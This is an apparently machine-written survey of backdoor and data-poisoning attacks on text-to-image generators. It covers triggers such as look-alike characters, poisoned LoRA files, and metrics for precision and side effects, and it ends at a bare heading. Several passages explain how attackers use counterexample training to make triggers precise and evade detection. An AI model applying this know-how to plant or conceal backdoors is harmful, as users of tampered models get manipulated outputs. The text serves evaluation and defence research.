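# Precision and side effects of backdoor and data poisoning attacks on text-to-image generators

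## How text-to-image generators work and how they are poisoned

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E and FLUX. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, which their makers mostly copy from the web. Many users then adapt a published model to their own purposes or download someone else's adaptation. These practices give outsiders a chance to tamper with the model. A successful attacker can make the generator draw a cat when a user asks for a dog, or put a brand's logo on a backpack, and usually wants its other pictures to stay the same. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the generator uses the words of a prompt.

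### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" into words or pieces of words and looks up each piece's number in a fixed dictionary. The text encoder, a neural network, turns those numbers into vectors called embeddings. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Prompts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, so the embedding of "a photo of a puppy" is near that of "a photo of a dog". This helps a generator handle wordings that were not in its training data, but it is also a reason to expect that tampering with one prompt will affect prompts with similar meanings.

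The picture starts as random noise, which a second network, the denoiser, removes in many small steps. The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels, which saves a great deal of computing. This design goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). During training, the denoiser receives a compressed image with a known amount of noise mixed in, plus the embedding of the caption, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖². Here z_t is the noisy image at step t, c is the caption's embedding, ε is the added noise and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. The formula doesn't measure whether the caption is true, so if enough pictures of cats have captions about dogs, the network learns that pairing too.

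The embeddings reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query vector for each region of the unfinished image, and a key and a value vector for each word of the prompt. The better a word's key matches a region's query, the more that word's value contributes to the region. For example, a region that is turning into a dog's head draws mostly on "dog". The layer's output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The keys and values are the embeddings multiplied by two learned matrices, so someone who edits those matrices can change what a word contributes to the picture without changing the text encoder. After the last denoising step, an image decoder expands the compressed result into pixels.

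Most of the attack studies worked with this design. Newer generators divide the work in the same way but use different components. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) traces the move from the U-Net, the convolutional network used as the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, to transformers, the architecture behind language models. The text encoder is now often a language model, such as Qwen3-VL in *SeFi-Image* (2026) or GPT-OSS in *Lens* (2026). The *Lens* system also has a separate module that rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts, which might remove a trigger before it reaches the encoder, though that would need testing. The Qwen-Image models, the focus of *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), process words and image regions in one joint attention stream with no separate cross-attention, so a finding about cross-attention in an early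 Stable Diffusion model may not carry over.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger is meant to switch on. The trigger can be a character, word, phrase, sentence form or meaning in the prompt. The target is what the attacker wants the model to produce. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, sorts targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the picture, an extra object, a swapped object and a change of style.

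Poisoning means corrupting the training data, while a backdoor is hidden behavior that a trigger activates, so one attack can involve both. An attacker who adds captions containing a trigger to a training set poisons the data to plant a backdoor. Editing a trained model's weights can plant a backdoor without any poisoned data. Posting many misleading dog pictures online poisons data without planting a backdoor, because the ordinary word "dog" produces the effect without a special trigger.

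Researchers do not use the terms "backdoor" and "poisoning" consistently. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, treat backdoors as a special case of poisoning. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, distinguish the two because, they say, a backdoor needs direct access to the model's weights or inference pipeline, but they then report their own poisoning results under the heading "Backdoor attack effectiveness". Classifying attacks by what the attacker had access to is therefore safer than relying on the label.

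### Where tampering gets in

Scraped training data is the easiest route for an attacker. According to Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, generators train on 500 million to 5 billion web images, and the people who assemble these collections do little more than filter out captions that fit their images badly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that an attacker could spend $1,000 to buy web domains that host suitable images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed how a model classified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. This was a CLIP model, which matches images to text but doesn't generate images, so the experiment is better evidence that attackers can gain access cheaply than that they can make a generator misbehave.

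Attackers can also target the text encoder, because many generators use a ready-made one from an outside source. Struppek and colleagues point out that applications usually run such an encoder without further training that might remove a backdoor. The denoiser is exposed when a user outsources training to another firm or starts from a model that a stranger has published. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) considers these two scenarios.

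Attackers can also poison add-on files. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small set of weight changes, often between 2 and 200 megabytes, that a user loads on top of a base model to get a particular character or style. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 868,069 LoRAs trained per month on the sharing platform Civitai. Users pick them by preview image and popularity, merge several into one and upload the result. The platforms check the pictures and text that accompany a file but have no tools to scan the weights. The paper's poisoned LoRAs achieved attack success rates of about 100% on Civitai and its competitor LibLib, and the effect survived more than five rounds of typical user merging. Merged files can therefore spread the tampering to people who never chose the poisoned LoRA.

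*LoRango* (2026) moves the trigger out of the prompt. The attack consists of two LoRA files, each harmless and useful alone, that redirect the images when a user loads them together. The partner file is the trigger, so a platform that tests files one at a time would not see the attack.

Learned tokens are smaller still. A method called Textual Inversion teaches a generator a new concept from a few pictures by adding one entry to the text encoder's dictionary. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, turned this into an attack by supplying mismatched pictures, so that the trigger "beautiful car" produces a Chow Chow. Their comparison with DreamBooth, a related method, is relevant to precision, the degree to which an effect stays confined to its trigger. With a new dictionary entry, the malicious embedding is present only when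 the whole trigger is in the prompt, so other prompts should be safe by design. DreamBooth reuses existing entries and retrains the denoiser, which must then connect the same words with both their old meaning and the new target. As a result, the target appears in some images and the ordinary object in others.

### From one odd character to no trigger at all

Attacks also differ in how specific a prompt must be to trigger them. The most selective respond only to a character that people rarely type. In Struppek and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion, replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one in a prompt about boats on a lake produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The attacker places the backdoor in the text encoder to impose a hidden description or add an attribute. *BlackMirror* (2026), a work on detection, includes a similar trigger in its example prompt "a phôto of a dog",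 though an attentive reader would notice this one.

BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, puts a backdoor into Stable Diffusion's denoiser. Text added to the prompt, such as a phrase, triggers the backdoor. Depending on the version of the attack, it stamps a patch on the image, swaps one object for another (a dog becomes a cat) or changes the style.

Common words make a much less conspicuous trigger. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) used pairs of them as triggers, so that a Stable Diffusion model asked for a president writing a letter would show a bald president in a red tie. The poisoned examples can come from an insider, the company itself, someone who publishes a tampered model, or the open web. The attack is meant to spread propaganda or advertising, and its victims are ordinary users who happen to type both words.

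Nightshade poisons a whole concept through scraped training data, so any prompt containing the word "dog" may produce an image of a cat. It does not use a hidden trigger.

In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that activates when a prompt combines a certain subject, action, object and scene, however it is worded. They plant it by editing the cross-attention matrices, and aim to evade defences that search for suspicious strings. The attack's breadth is hard to rank because it works with far more wordings than a fixed phrase would, but requires four elements together, while Nightshade requires one.

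Jang and colleagues dropped the condition entirely. Their imagined attacker is a company that wants people to see its logo. It blends the logo into the pictures of an attractive dataset, leaves the captions unchanged, and uploads the dataset for others to train on. The idea rests on a test in which the researchers further trained the model SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every image the model generated, even for prompts like "a cozy campfire scene".

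The main experiments used eight invented logos. When every training picture carried the logo, SDXL put it into 45% of images from ordinary prompts after training on a general collection, and into about 40% after training on tarot cards. When a quarter of the pictures carried it, the rates fell to 10.5% and 14%. The rate for a clean model should be close to zero, since SDXL had never seen these logos. FLUX, a newer model with a transformer as denoiser, reached 24% and 34% when every picture carried the logo, so the effect is not limited to the older design. Side effects were slight, with the score for how well images match their prompts falling from 0.314 to 0.313. Models trained on the poisoned model's output also reproduced the logo.

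These attacks altered a large share of the training data, though. That fits a scenario where someone downloads a whole poisoned dataset, but the results are weak evidence of what a few bad images among billions would do. The attack needed less altered data when it depended on a trigger word. When the researchers tied the logo to the word "backpack", altering 5% of the data produced a rate of 48.5%, higher than the trigger-free version reached with all of the data altered.

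### Mismatched and matching captions

The crudest poisoning attack pairs images with the wrong captions, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. Shan and colleagues call this a "dirty-label" attack and found that it works, but many of the mismatched pairs can be caught by a person or by a program that scores how well captions fit their images.

Poison with correct-looking captions takes quite different forms. Nightshade changes a real photograph of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but the generator's image encoder represents it much like a cat, so the caption no longer matches what the encoder represents. Naseh and colleagues instead leave details out of the caption. The picture does show a president writing, as the caption says, but the caption omits the baldness and the red tie. Silent Branding also works by omission. No single pair in its dataset is false,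 so checking pairs one by one is of little use, but the attack can be detected from the same logo recurring across many pictures.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) claims the first "clean-label" backdoor for these generators. The attack adds nearly invisible noise to the images and uses synonyms and rearranged syntax as the trigger. Whether it is the first depends on how "clean-label" is defined, because the 2024 word-pair backdoor already used captions that fit their images well enough to pass a standard filter.

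### Who wants precision and who wants spread

A backdoor is useful only until someone finds it, and users would discard an encoder that spoiled ordinary prompts. *Rickrolling the Artist* therefore trains its altered encoder with a two-part objective. One part rewards producing the target when the trigger is present, and the other penalises any change in the embeddings of clean prompts. Lin and colleagues include both requirements in their general formula for backdoor training. Near misses, such as prompts containing half of a two-word trigger, are a harder test than typical prompts, and an attack that behaves normally on typical prompts can still fail on them.

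Attackers differ in how narrow they want the trigger to be. Chen and colleagues, in their work on LoRA files, describe both extremes. One of their attacks unlocks harmful content with a secret key, so every accidental activation is a risk to the attacker. The other attaches propaganda to general keywords that the attacker hopes many people will use. Even then, the attacker wants to limit the effect to those keywords, because a political figure who appears in unrelated pictures raises suspicion.

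Artists who poison their own work have less need to hide the effect, because they want companies to leave their images alone, and a company that fears poisoned images may do so. Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for image owners whose requests not to be scraped cannot be enforced, and 250,000 people downloaded it within five days of release. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, said on a University of Chicago podcast that it should give "a little bit of teeth to copyright". These artists also benefit when the damage spreads to related concepts, which Shan and colleagues call "bleed-through" and list among the tool's benefits. If only the word "dog" were spoiled, the company could quietly replace it with "big puppy" in every prompt.

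How much damage the developers want to cause is less clear. MediaNama (2024) quotes them as saying that the goal is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive. In the University of Chicago Magazine, however, Zhao described a "model implosion" in which a generator with 500 poisoned prompts can produce only random pixels. The two statements are consistent if the implosion is a threat that AI companies can avert by licensing data. The developers cautioned that these companies would find ways around the tool, so the threat may not last.

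## How precision and side effects are measured

Researchers measure how far an attack's effect spreads by generating images from chosen prompts and counting or scoring what appears in them. Most studies choose from the same five measures, none of which covers both precision and side effects.

### Counting activations

The attack success rate is the share of images from triggered prompts that show the attacker's intended effect. If a trigger should turn dogs into cats and 90 of 100 triggered images show a cat, the rate is 90%. When there are thousands of images, researchers usually use another AI model to decide which ones count. The developers of BadT2I trained three classifiers for this. The test introduced with the EvilEdit attack uses a ready-made image classifier, but Lin and colleagues point out that its fixed labels often don't closely match the attacker's target. Lin and colleagues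 instead asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture is a black-and-white photo.

These judges make mistakes. In 2024, Naseh and colleagues compared the judgments of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with those of people. For an attack that put a top hat on Einstein, LLaVA and the people both gave a rate of 73.4%, but they disagreed on nearly one image in ten, and the errors cancelled out in the total.

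The success rate covers triggered prompts only, so an attack that produced its target image for every prompt would score 100%. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the full trigger that activate the backdoor anyway. It depends heavily on which prompts the tester picks. Chen and colleagues, who studied semantic backdoors, report a rate of 3.04% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for fragments of trigger prompts, the kind of text they had trained the model to ignore. The rate was 17.8% for rewritten prompts that lacked only the scene.

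*TrojanWorld* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that plan with a learned simulation of their surroundings, warns that an attack may also have a low false trigger rate simply because it rarely works at all. A false trigger rate of 0% is much stronger evidence of precision when the attack's success rate is 95% than when it is 5%.

### Scoring the images

To look for side effects, most studies also score images from ordinary prompts. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a vector of 2,048 features, and FID reduces each set to the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its vectors. The distance is

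‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½),

where r stands for the real images and g for the generated ones. Lower is better. If an attack makes pictures blurry or makes them all look alike, FID should rise. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, an attack on the text encoder called IBA roughly doubled it, from 24.49 to 48.70.

FID uses only the mean and covariance, so very bad images can get a good score. In *What FID Hides*, Hao Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. They still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a set of genuine photographs. Part of the problem is that small samples inflate the score. In another test in the paper, the FID between two sets of real images was 24.3 with 2,000 images and 1.99 with 25,000, so values from studies with different sample sizes are not comparable.

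FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that with a very varied reference set, FID can get worse while the pictures get better. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) lists pairs of recent generators that have almost the same FID but clearly differ on another measure of quality. A small change in FID after an attack is therefore poor evidence that the attack damaged the generator or that it left the generator unharmed.

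FID also has a more basic limitation for backdoors because it doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) explains that it measures only realism and diversity. A model that generates a realistic cat for every dog prompt could therefore have an excellent FID.

CLIP similarity should detect an image of a cat when the prompt asks for something else. A CLIP model turns the prompt and the image into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. (Some studies multiply it by 100, so 0.26 and 26 are the same score.) But the score is of little use for details that the prompt leaves open. When Naseh and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion XL, the share of images showing a bald president in a red tie rose from 12.0% to 64.6%, while CLIP similarity only went from 19.8 to 19.7,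 because the images still showed a president writing, as the prompts asked.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better match, either. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), images from an early Stable Diffusion model scored higher than real photographs did with their own captions, although human annotators thought the photographs matched best. Scores are also not comparable between prompts, according to Chen and Zhu (2026) in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, so 0.28 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. They compare the clean and attacked models only on the same prompt. They score images with an unmodified copy of CLIP, which is a sensible precaution when the attack has altered the CLIP encoder inside the generator.

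FID can improve while CLIP similarity gets worse, so measuring only FID can make a backdoored model look slightly better than the clean one. The semantic backdoor, for example, improved the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 24.49 to 23.83 but lowered its CLIP similarity on clean prompts from 26.44 to 25.32.

### Bias rate and the clean baseline

The bias rate is the share of generated images that show a given attribute, such as the professor being female. It picks up changes that CLIP similarity misses, but only in the attribute the tester thought to check. If a backdoor that makes professors female also made them younger, the rate for "female" wouldn't reveal it.

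Naseh and colleagues point out that the bias rate can be measured on a model with or without an attack. On a clean model, it shows the bias the model already has, and a rate from an attacked model is hard to interpret without this baseline. Suppose an attacker wants a model to draw librarians with glasses whenever a prompt contains a trigger, and 70% of the triggered images show glasses. If the clean model draws glasses in 65% of images for the same prompts, the attack has added five percentage points. If the clean model does so in 5% of images, the attack accounts for nearly all of the glasses. The baseline also matters for false triggers. If prompts with half the trigger produce glasses in 66% of images, a tester who didn't know about the 65% would think the attack was very imprecise.

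The target of a real attack can be this common. One attack by Naseh and colleagues was meant to make Chinese people look old in pictures of them eating, but the clean model already made them look old in 43.9% of images.

The clean and attacked models should be compared on the same prompts and preferably the same random seeds, which fix the noise each picture starts from. Otherwise, some of the difference between their pictures is due to chance. Chen and Zhu matched the seeds and added a second baseline, a model whose text encoder they had trained further on harmless data. Any further training changes a model somewhat, and this baseline gives an idea of how much. They ran it only on general prompts, though, so it doesn't show how much harmless training would change the pictures for prompts close to the attack's target.

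### What the BackdoorDM benchmark includes

BackdoorDM is a good guide to standard practice because it collects the measures from earlier work and applies them to nine attacks. Lin and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has three groups of measures:

- **Model specificity** covers triggered prompts. It includes the attack success rate, the CLIP similarity between the image and the target, and a "preservation success rate" for the parts of the prompt that the attack should leave alone. If a trigger turns a picture of a cat in an orange suitcase black and white, for instance, there should still be a cat in a suitcase.
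- **Model utility** covers clean prompts. It includes FID, CLIP similarity, a checklist of the prompt's contents that GPT-4o works through, and LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.
- **Attack efficiency** is the running time and the amount of poisoned data that an attack needs.

The preservation rate improves on using a success rate alone, which would not show that the suitcase had vanished. But "specificity" is a confusing name for readers interested in precision, because every measure in that group uses the full trigger. The benchmark has no false trigger rate, no test of related concepts and no bias rate.

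Some newer work still uses only two groups of prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a detection study, sampled 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Near misses are probably rare in such a sample unless someone adds them.

### How averages hide local damage

Chen and Zhu argue that the usual tests on clean prompts miss even severe damage. In one example, a backdoor links a trigger to black-and-white photography. A user who doesn't know about the trigger asks for "a black and white photo of a cat" and gets a cat in colour. Earlier evaluations had found hardly any loss on clean prompts, a result Chen and Zhu call a "statistical illusion". Prompts about the target make up such a small part of a general test set that the model can fail on them with little effect on the mean score.

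A model's average CLIP similarity can hide a large loss on a few prompts. Suppose a test has 2,000 prompts that all score 0.300 before the attack, and 20 of them concern the target. If those 20 each lose 0.10 and the others lose nothing, the total loss is 2.0, or 0.001 per prompt. The model's average falls only to 0.299, although the 20 prompts have lost a third of their score.

The drop under the Silent Branding attack was the same size. We can't tell from the average whether the attack did hidden damage.

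Chen and Zhu tested many prompts close to the target. They combined 20 subjects with six ways of asking for black and white, such as "grayscale photo", and compared these 120 prompts with 120 controls that used neutral words such as "photo". Losses on the black-and-white prompts reached 0.10, while losses on the controls stayed near zero. But local damage isn't inevitable, since they found no significant average loss around the target when it was a dog.

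Averages can also hide changes that are not local. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the VillanDiffusion attack left both FID and CLIP similarity on clean prompts within 0.01 of the clean model's values. Yet its LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images, was 0.67, the highest of the seven attacks. The images differed greatly from the original model's, though they were not necessarily worse.

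### How many prompts, and which kinds

If a backdoor never activates in a test of 100 independent prompts without the full trigger, the tester can rule out only false trigger rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no activations is (1 − p)^100, which is 4.8% for p = 3%. At that rate, a million such prompts would still produce about 30,000 unwanted activations. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no activations is 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.3% takes about 1,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues report a false trigger rate of 0.0% for unrelated prompts, based on a set of 100.

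The prompts also have to be independent, so a large number of images can be misleading. Naseh and colleagues calculated each bias rate from 6,000 images, using 300 prompts with 20 seeds each. If activation depends mostly on the wording, 20 images from one prompt provide little more information than one image. If such a test found no activations, the upper limit on the true rate would be between 0.05%, for 6,000 independent trials, and 1%, for 300. Naseh and colleagues' results show how much the wording can matter. The prompt "a doctor reading a book" produced the intended effect in all 1,000 images, but the rate was 80.8% across 300 varied prompts with the same two trigger words.

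Even a very large sample doesn't show how a backdoor responds to kinds of prompt that the tester left out. A backdoor that never activates on ten thousand landscape prompts may still activate on prompts that contain half the trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoored LoRA files, found that most fragments of a trigger, and most words with similar embeddings, could also set off the backdoor.

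A good test therefore needs four groups of prompts, each large enough to give a rate of its own, and it needs to run all of them on the clean model as well. For the backdoor that produces a Chow Chow when a prompt contains "beautiful car", they could look like this:

- **Full trigger:** "a beautiful car by the sea", along with many other sentences that contain the phrase. These give the attack success rate.
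- **Incomplete trigger:** "a car by the sea" and "a beautiful house". These give the false trigger rate, with a separate figure for each missing part.
- **Related to the trigger or target:** "a lovely automobile" is close to the trigger, while "a Chow Chow on a lawn" and "a husky" are close to the target. The tester should check these both for unwanted dogs and for damage to the thing the user asked for, since a backdoor can spoil ordinary requests for its own target.
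- **Unrelated:** "a bowl of soup" and other everyday requests. FID and average CLIP similarity are most useful here, where the question is whether the attack has damaged the model as a whole.

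## Whether part of a trigger activates the backdoor

A backdoor whose trigger has several parts may activate when only some of them are present. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tried to trigger BadT2I with common words instead of an invisible character. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to add a patch to the image whenever a prompt began with "I love diffusion", but the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words.

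They then also trained the model to respond as the clean model would to prompts with only part of the phrase and to prompts with the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. Afterwards, only the complete phrase at the start of a prompt produced the patch. But the evidence is a small set of sample images without any rates, so misfires on a few prompts in a hundred could have gone unnoticed.

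### Why part of a trigger can be enough

The original training did not require the model to respond only to the whole phrase. It paired prompts containing the full phrase with patched images, and ordinary captions with ordinary images. A model that adds the patch whenever a prompt contains "diffusion" would get practically every example right, because ordinary captions hardly ever contain that word. Its training loss would be about the same as that of a model that requires all three words, so the model may learn whichever rule is easier. A counterexample such as "diffusion a dog on a beach", paired with a picture of a dog without the patch, would increase the loss only for the looser rule.

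The way generators represent text also makes a backdoor more likely to activate on prompts that resemble its trigger. Chen and colleagues, whose semantic backdoor responds to a scene described in any wording, derive a bound that helps explain why. If the embeddings of two prompts differ by at most ε, the value vectors that a cross-attention layer computes from them differ by at most ε‖W_v‖, where ‖W_v‖ is the size of the matrix that produces the values. A similar bound holds for the keys. With some further assumptions, the layer's output can't differ much either.

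They use this result to explain why rewordings of a trigger activate the backdoor. But the bound depends only on the distance between the embeddings, and a prompt that lacks one part of the trigger can be as close to the full trigger as a rewording is. The model will learn to respond to the rewording and ignore the incomplete trigger only if its training examples require it to distinguish such small differences.

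### Training with counterexamples

Chen and colleagues measured how much counterexamples reduce activation by incomplete triggers. One of their triggers is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and its target is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. For counterexamples, they took fragments of the trigger sentences, such as "the cat in the yard", and trained the model to treat them normally. Without this training, incomplete triggers activated the backdoor 77.78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL. With it, the rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100% on both models.

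The researchers also varied the weight given to the counterexamples in training. Even the lightest weight brought the false trigger rate below 30% on both models. At weights above the one they chose, the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose to 7.29%, fell to 1.22%, rose to 3.04% and fell to 0.30% at the heaviest weight, where attack success was 95.86%. On SDXL, the rate fell to 1.82% and then rose to about 10%, while attack success fell as low as 72.56%. Too much weight therefore made the SDXL backdoor less reliable without making it more precise.

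Some of this unevenness may be chance. Nearly all the rates correspond to whole numbers out of 329, so 3.04% probably means ten activations and 1.22% four. Each setting also required training a new model. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with six random seeds but don't report false trigger rates for those runs.

Counterexamples can lower attack success because what a model learns from them can spread to the real trigger. Zhai and colleagues further trained a backdoored model on normal images whose captions sometimes contained the trigger at a random position. The backdoor gradually weakened, although further training on ordinary captions had left it working. An attacker who wants a narrow trigger therefore has to train the model on both the real trigger and the counterexamples often enough for it to tell them apart.

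Counterexamples had a similar benefit for a trigger that is a sentence form. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the IBA attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They made counterexamples by swapping, adding or deleting words in the trigger sentences. Without these, attack success rose from 97.5% to 100%, but harmless prompts also activated the backdoor. They give no false trigger rate, but they report indirect evidence from a detector that alters prompts and checks whether the images stay alike. It flagged every triggered prompt when the model was trained without counterexamples and 14.5% when it was trained with them, which suggests that without counterexamples most altered prompts still produced the target.

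### Which part is missing

The 3.04% and 5.72% that Chen and colleagues report probably make the attack look more precise than it is, because the test fragments were of the same kind as the training fragments. For a harder second test, they had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, write versions of the cat scene with different parts missing or changed, and used 100 prompts of each type. The table gives the share that activated the backdoor. The similarity columns give the average similarity between the prompts' embeddings and those of the full trigger, with a maximum of 1. This score compares two texts, unlike the usual CLIP similarity, which compares a text with an image.

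| Prompt type | Example | SD 1.5: activated | SD 1.5: similarity | SDXL: activated | SDXL: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" | 100% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.94 |
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0.91 |
| No action | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 0.76 | 13.4% | 0.93 |
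| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.72 | 0.0% | 0.89 |
| No place | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 0.73 | 30.0% | 0.92 |
| Two parts missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 0.72 | 2.0% | 0.89 |
| Three parts missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0% | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.84 |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 0.68 | 8.0% | 0.91 |
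| Unrelated | "The people at the beach are enjoying watching the kite" | 0.0% | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.78 |

The false trigger rate across the four types with one part missing averages 10.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20.3% on SDXL, each about three and a half times the rate for fragments. Training on fragments helped, but less so on complete sentences that a user might type.

The two models also differ in which parts they require. Prompts without the cat activated the backdoor more than five times as often on SDXL as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Prompts without the butterfly had the lowest rate of the four on both models, so the butterfly may matter more than the rest of the scene. The test can't settle this, because some of its prompts change more than one part. The example without a subject also changes the action, because nobody is chasing the butterfly. The examples that remove the place or the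 action come closer to changing only one part. Chen and colleagues measured attack success for five trigger-target pairs but give this breakdown only for the cat scene, and another scene might depend on different parts.

Gaps in the training fragments could explain some of the false triggers. Each fragment is an unbroken piece of a sentence, and in all the listed trigger sentences the verb comes between the cat and the butterfly. The model was therefore never trained on a counterexample that lacked only the action. But the gaps can't explain all the false triggers. Cutting the end off "The cat chased a butterfly across the yard" produces a counterexample that lacks only the place, and prompts without the place still had the highest rate of false triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

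### Similarity to the full trigger

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompts less similar to the full trigger generally activate the backdoor less often. This is roughly right across the whole table. For the eight prompt types other than the full trigger, the rank correlation between similarity and activation is about 0.66 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.83 on SDXL, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. Much of this correlation comes from prompts about something else, which have low similarity and never activate the backdoor.

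Among prompts that nearly match the trigger, similarity to the trigger is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor activates. On SDXL, prompts without a subject and prompts about a similar scene both have a similarity score of 0.91, but prompts without a subject activated the backdoor in 37.8% of cases and those about a similar scene in 8.0%. Prompts without an action had the highest score, 0.93, but activated it in only 13.4% of cases. These gaps are too large to be chance in samples of 100. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts with two parts missing scored 0.72 and never activated the backdoor, while prompts without a subject scored 0.66 and activated it in 7.0% of cases. Prompts without an object activated it in 3.0% of cases, but the difference between 3.0% and 7.0% could easily be chance.

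The rewordings of the full trigger ranged from 0.65 to 0.94 in similarity to the training sentences, and all of them activated the backdoor. Prompts without an action averaged 0.76 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, well within that range, but 85.5% of them did not activate it. A tester therefore can't pick a similarity threshold and assume that every prompt below it is safe.

Backdoors in language models vary just as much. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), one word of the trigger "tell me seriously" activated the backdoor 20.94% of the time, and the full phrase activated it 99.23% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors.

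### Look-alike characters and misspellings

A Cyrillic "o" looks the same as a Latin one, but a computer stores it as a different character, which makes it easier for a model to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. In 2022 experiments by Struppek and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a backdoored encoder and a clean one led to nearly the same images when prompts used ordinary letters. The researchers also put 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character and target. When they used this encoder for an image search and changed only the trigger character in the query, the results matched each character's target.

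For attacks that replaced the whole picture, Struppek and colleagues trained the encoder on prompts in which every Latin "o" was changed to a Cyrillic one. Changing a single "o" was usually enough to activate the backdoor, but some prompts needed more changes before all traces of the original request disappeared.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, used a Cyrillic "a" to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitate Van Gogh, with a success rate of 94.24%. On ordinary prompts, FID rose only from 17.12 to 17.99. Neither group reports what happens with a similar character that the attacker did not train on, such as a Greek "o" in place of the Cyrillic one. Both evaluated their attacks on English captions, but Russian prompts would often contain the trigger because the Cyrillic "o" is common in Russian.

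Misspelling a trigger word can also stop a backdoor from activating. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, altered prompts before they reached the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They replaced look-alike characters with Latin letters, swapped or translated words, and added small spelling errors. One backdoor made the model draw a Chow Chow for "beautiful car", but the prompt "beautful car" produced a car. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% for this trigger, for an invented word planted in the same way, and for two look-alike characters. The result for the characters is little evidence about near misses, because the defence removes them.

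Two triggers planted with the VillanDiffusion attack worked more often after the changes. "Latte coffee" still activated the backdoor in 28% of cases, and the invented word "mignneko" did so in 30%. Chew and colleagues combined several kinds of change and applied them at random, so these figures don't show which misspellings or synonyms still worked, or whether some prompts kept the trigger intact.

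The difference may come from where each attack puts the backdoor. The attack with "beautiful car" moves the trigger's embedding towards the Chow Chow and away from the embeddings of similar phrases. The embedding of a misspelling or a synonym such as "beautiful automobile" stays where it was, so that phrase still produces a car. VillanDiffusion changes the denoiser but not the text encoder, so a slightly altered trigger can still have an embedding close to the original, and the denoiser may respond to both. This explanation would fit the *TokenScanner* results on trigger fragments and similar words in LoRA files.

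### Triggers that need a matching concept or component

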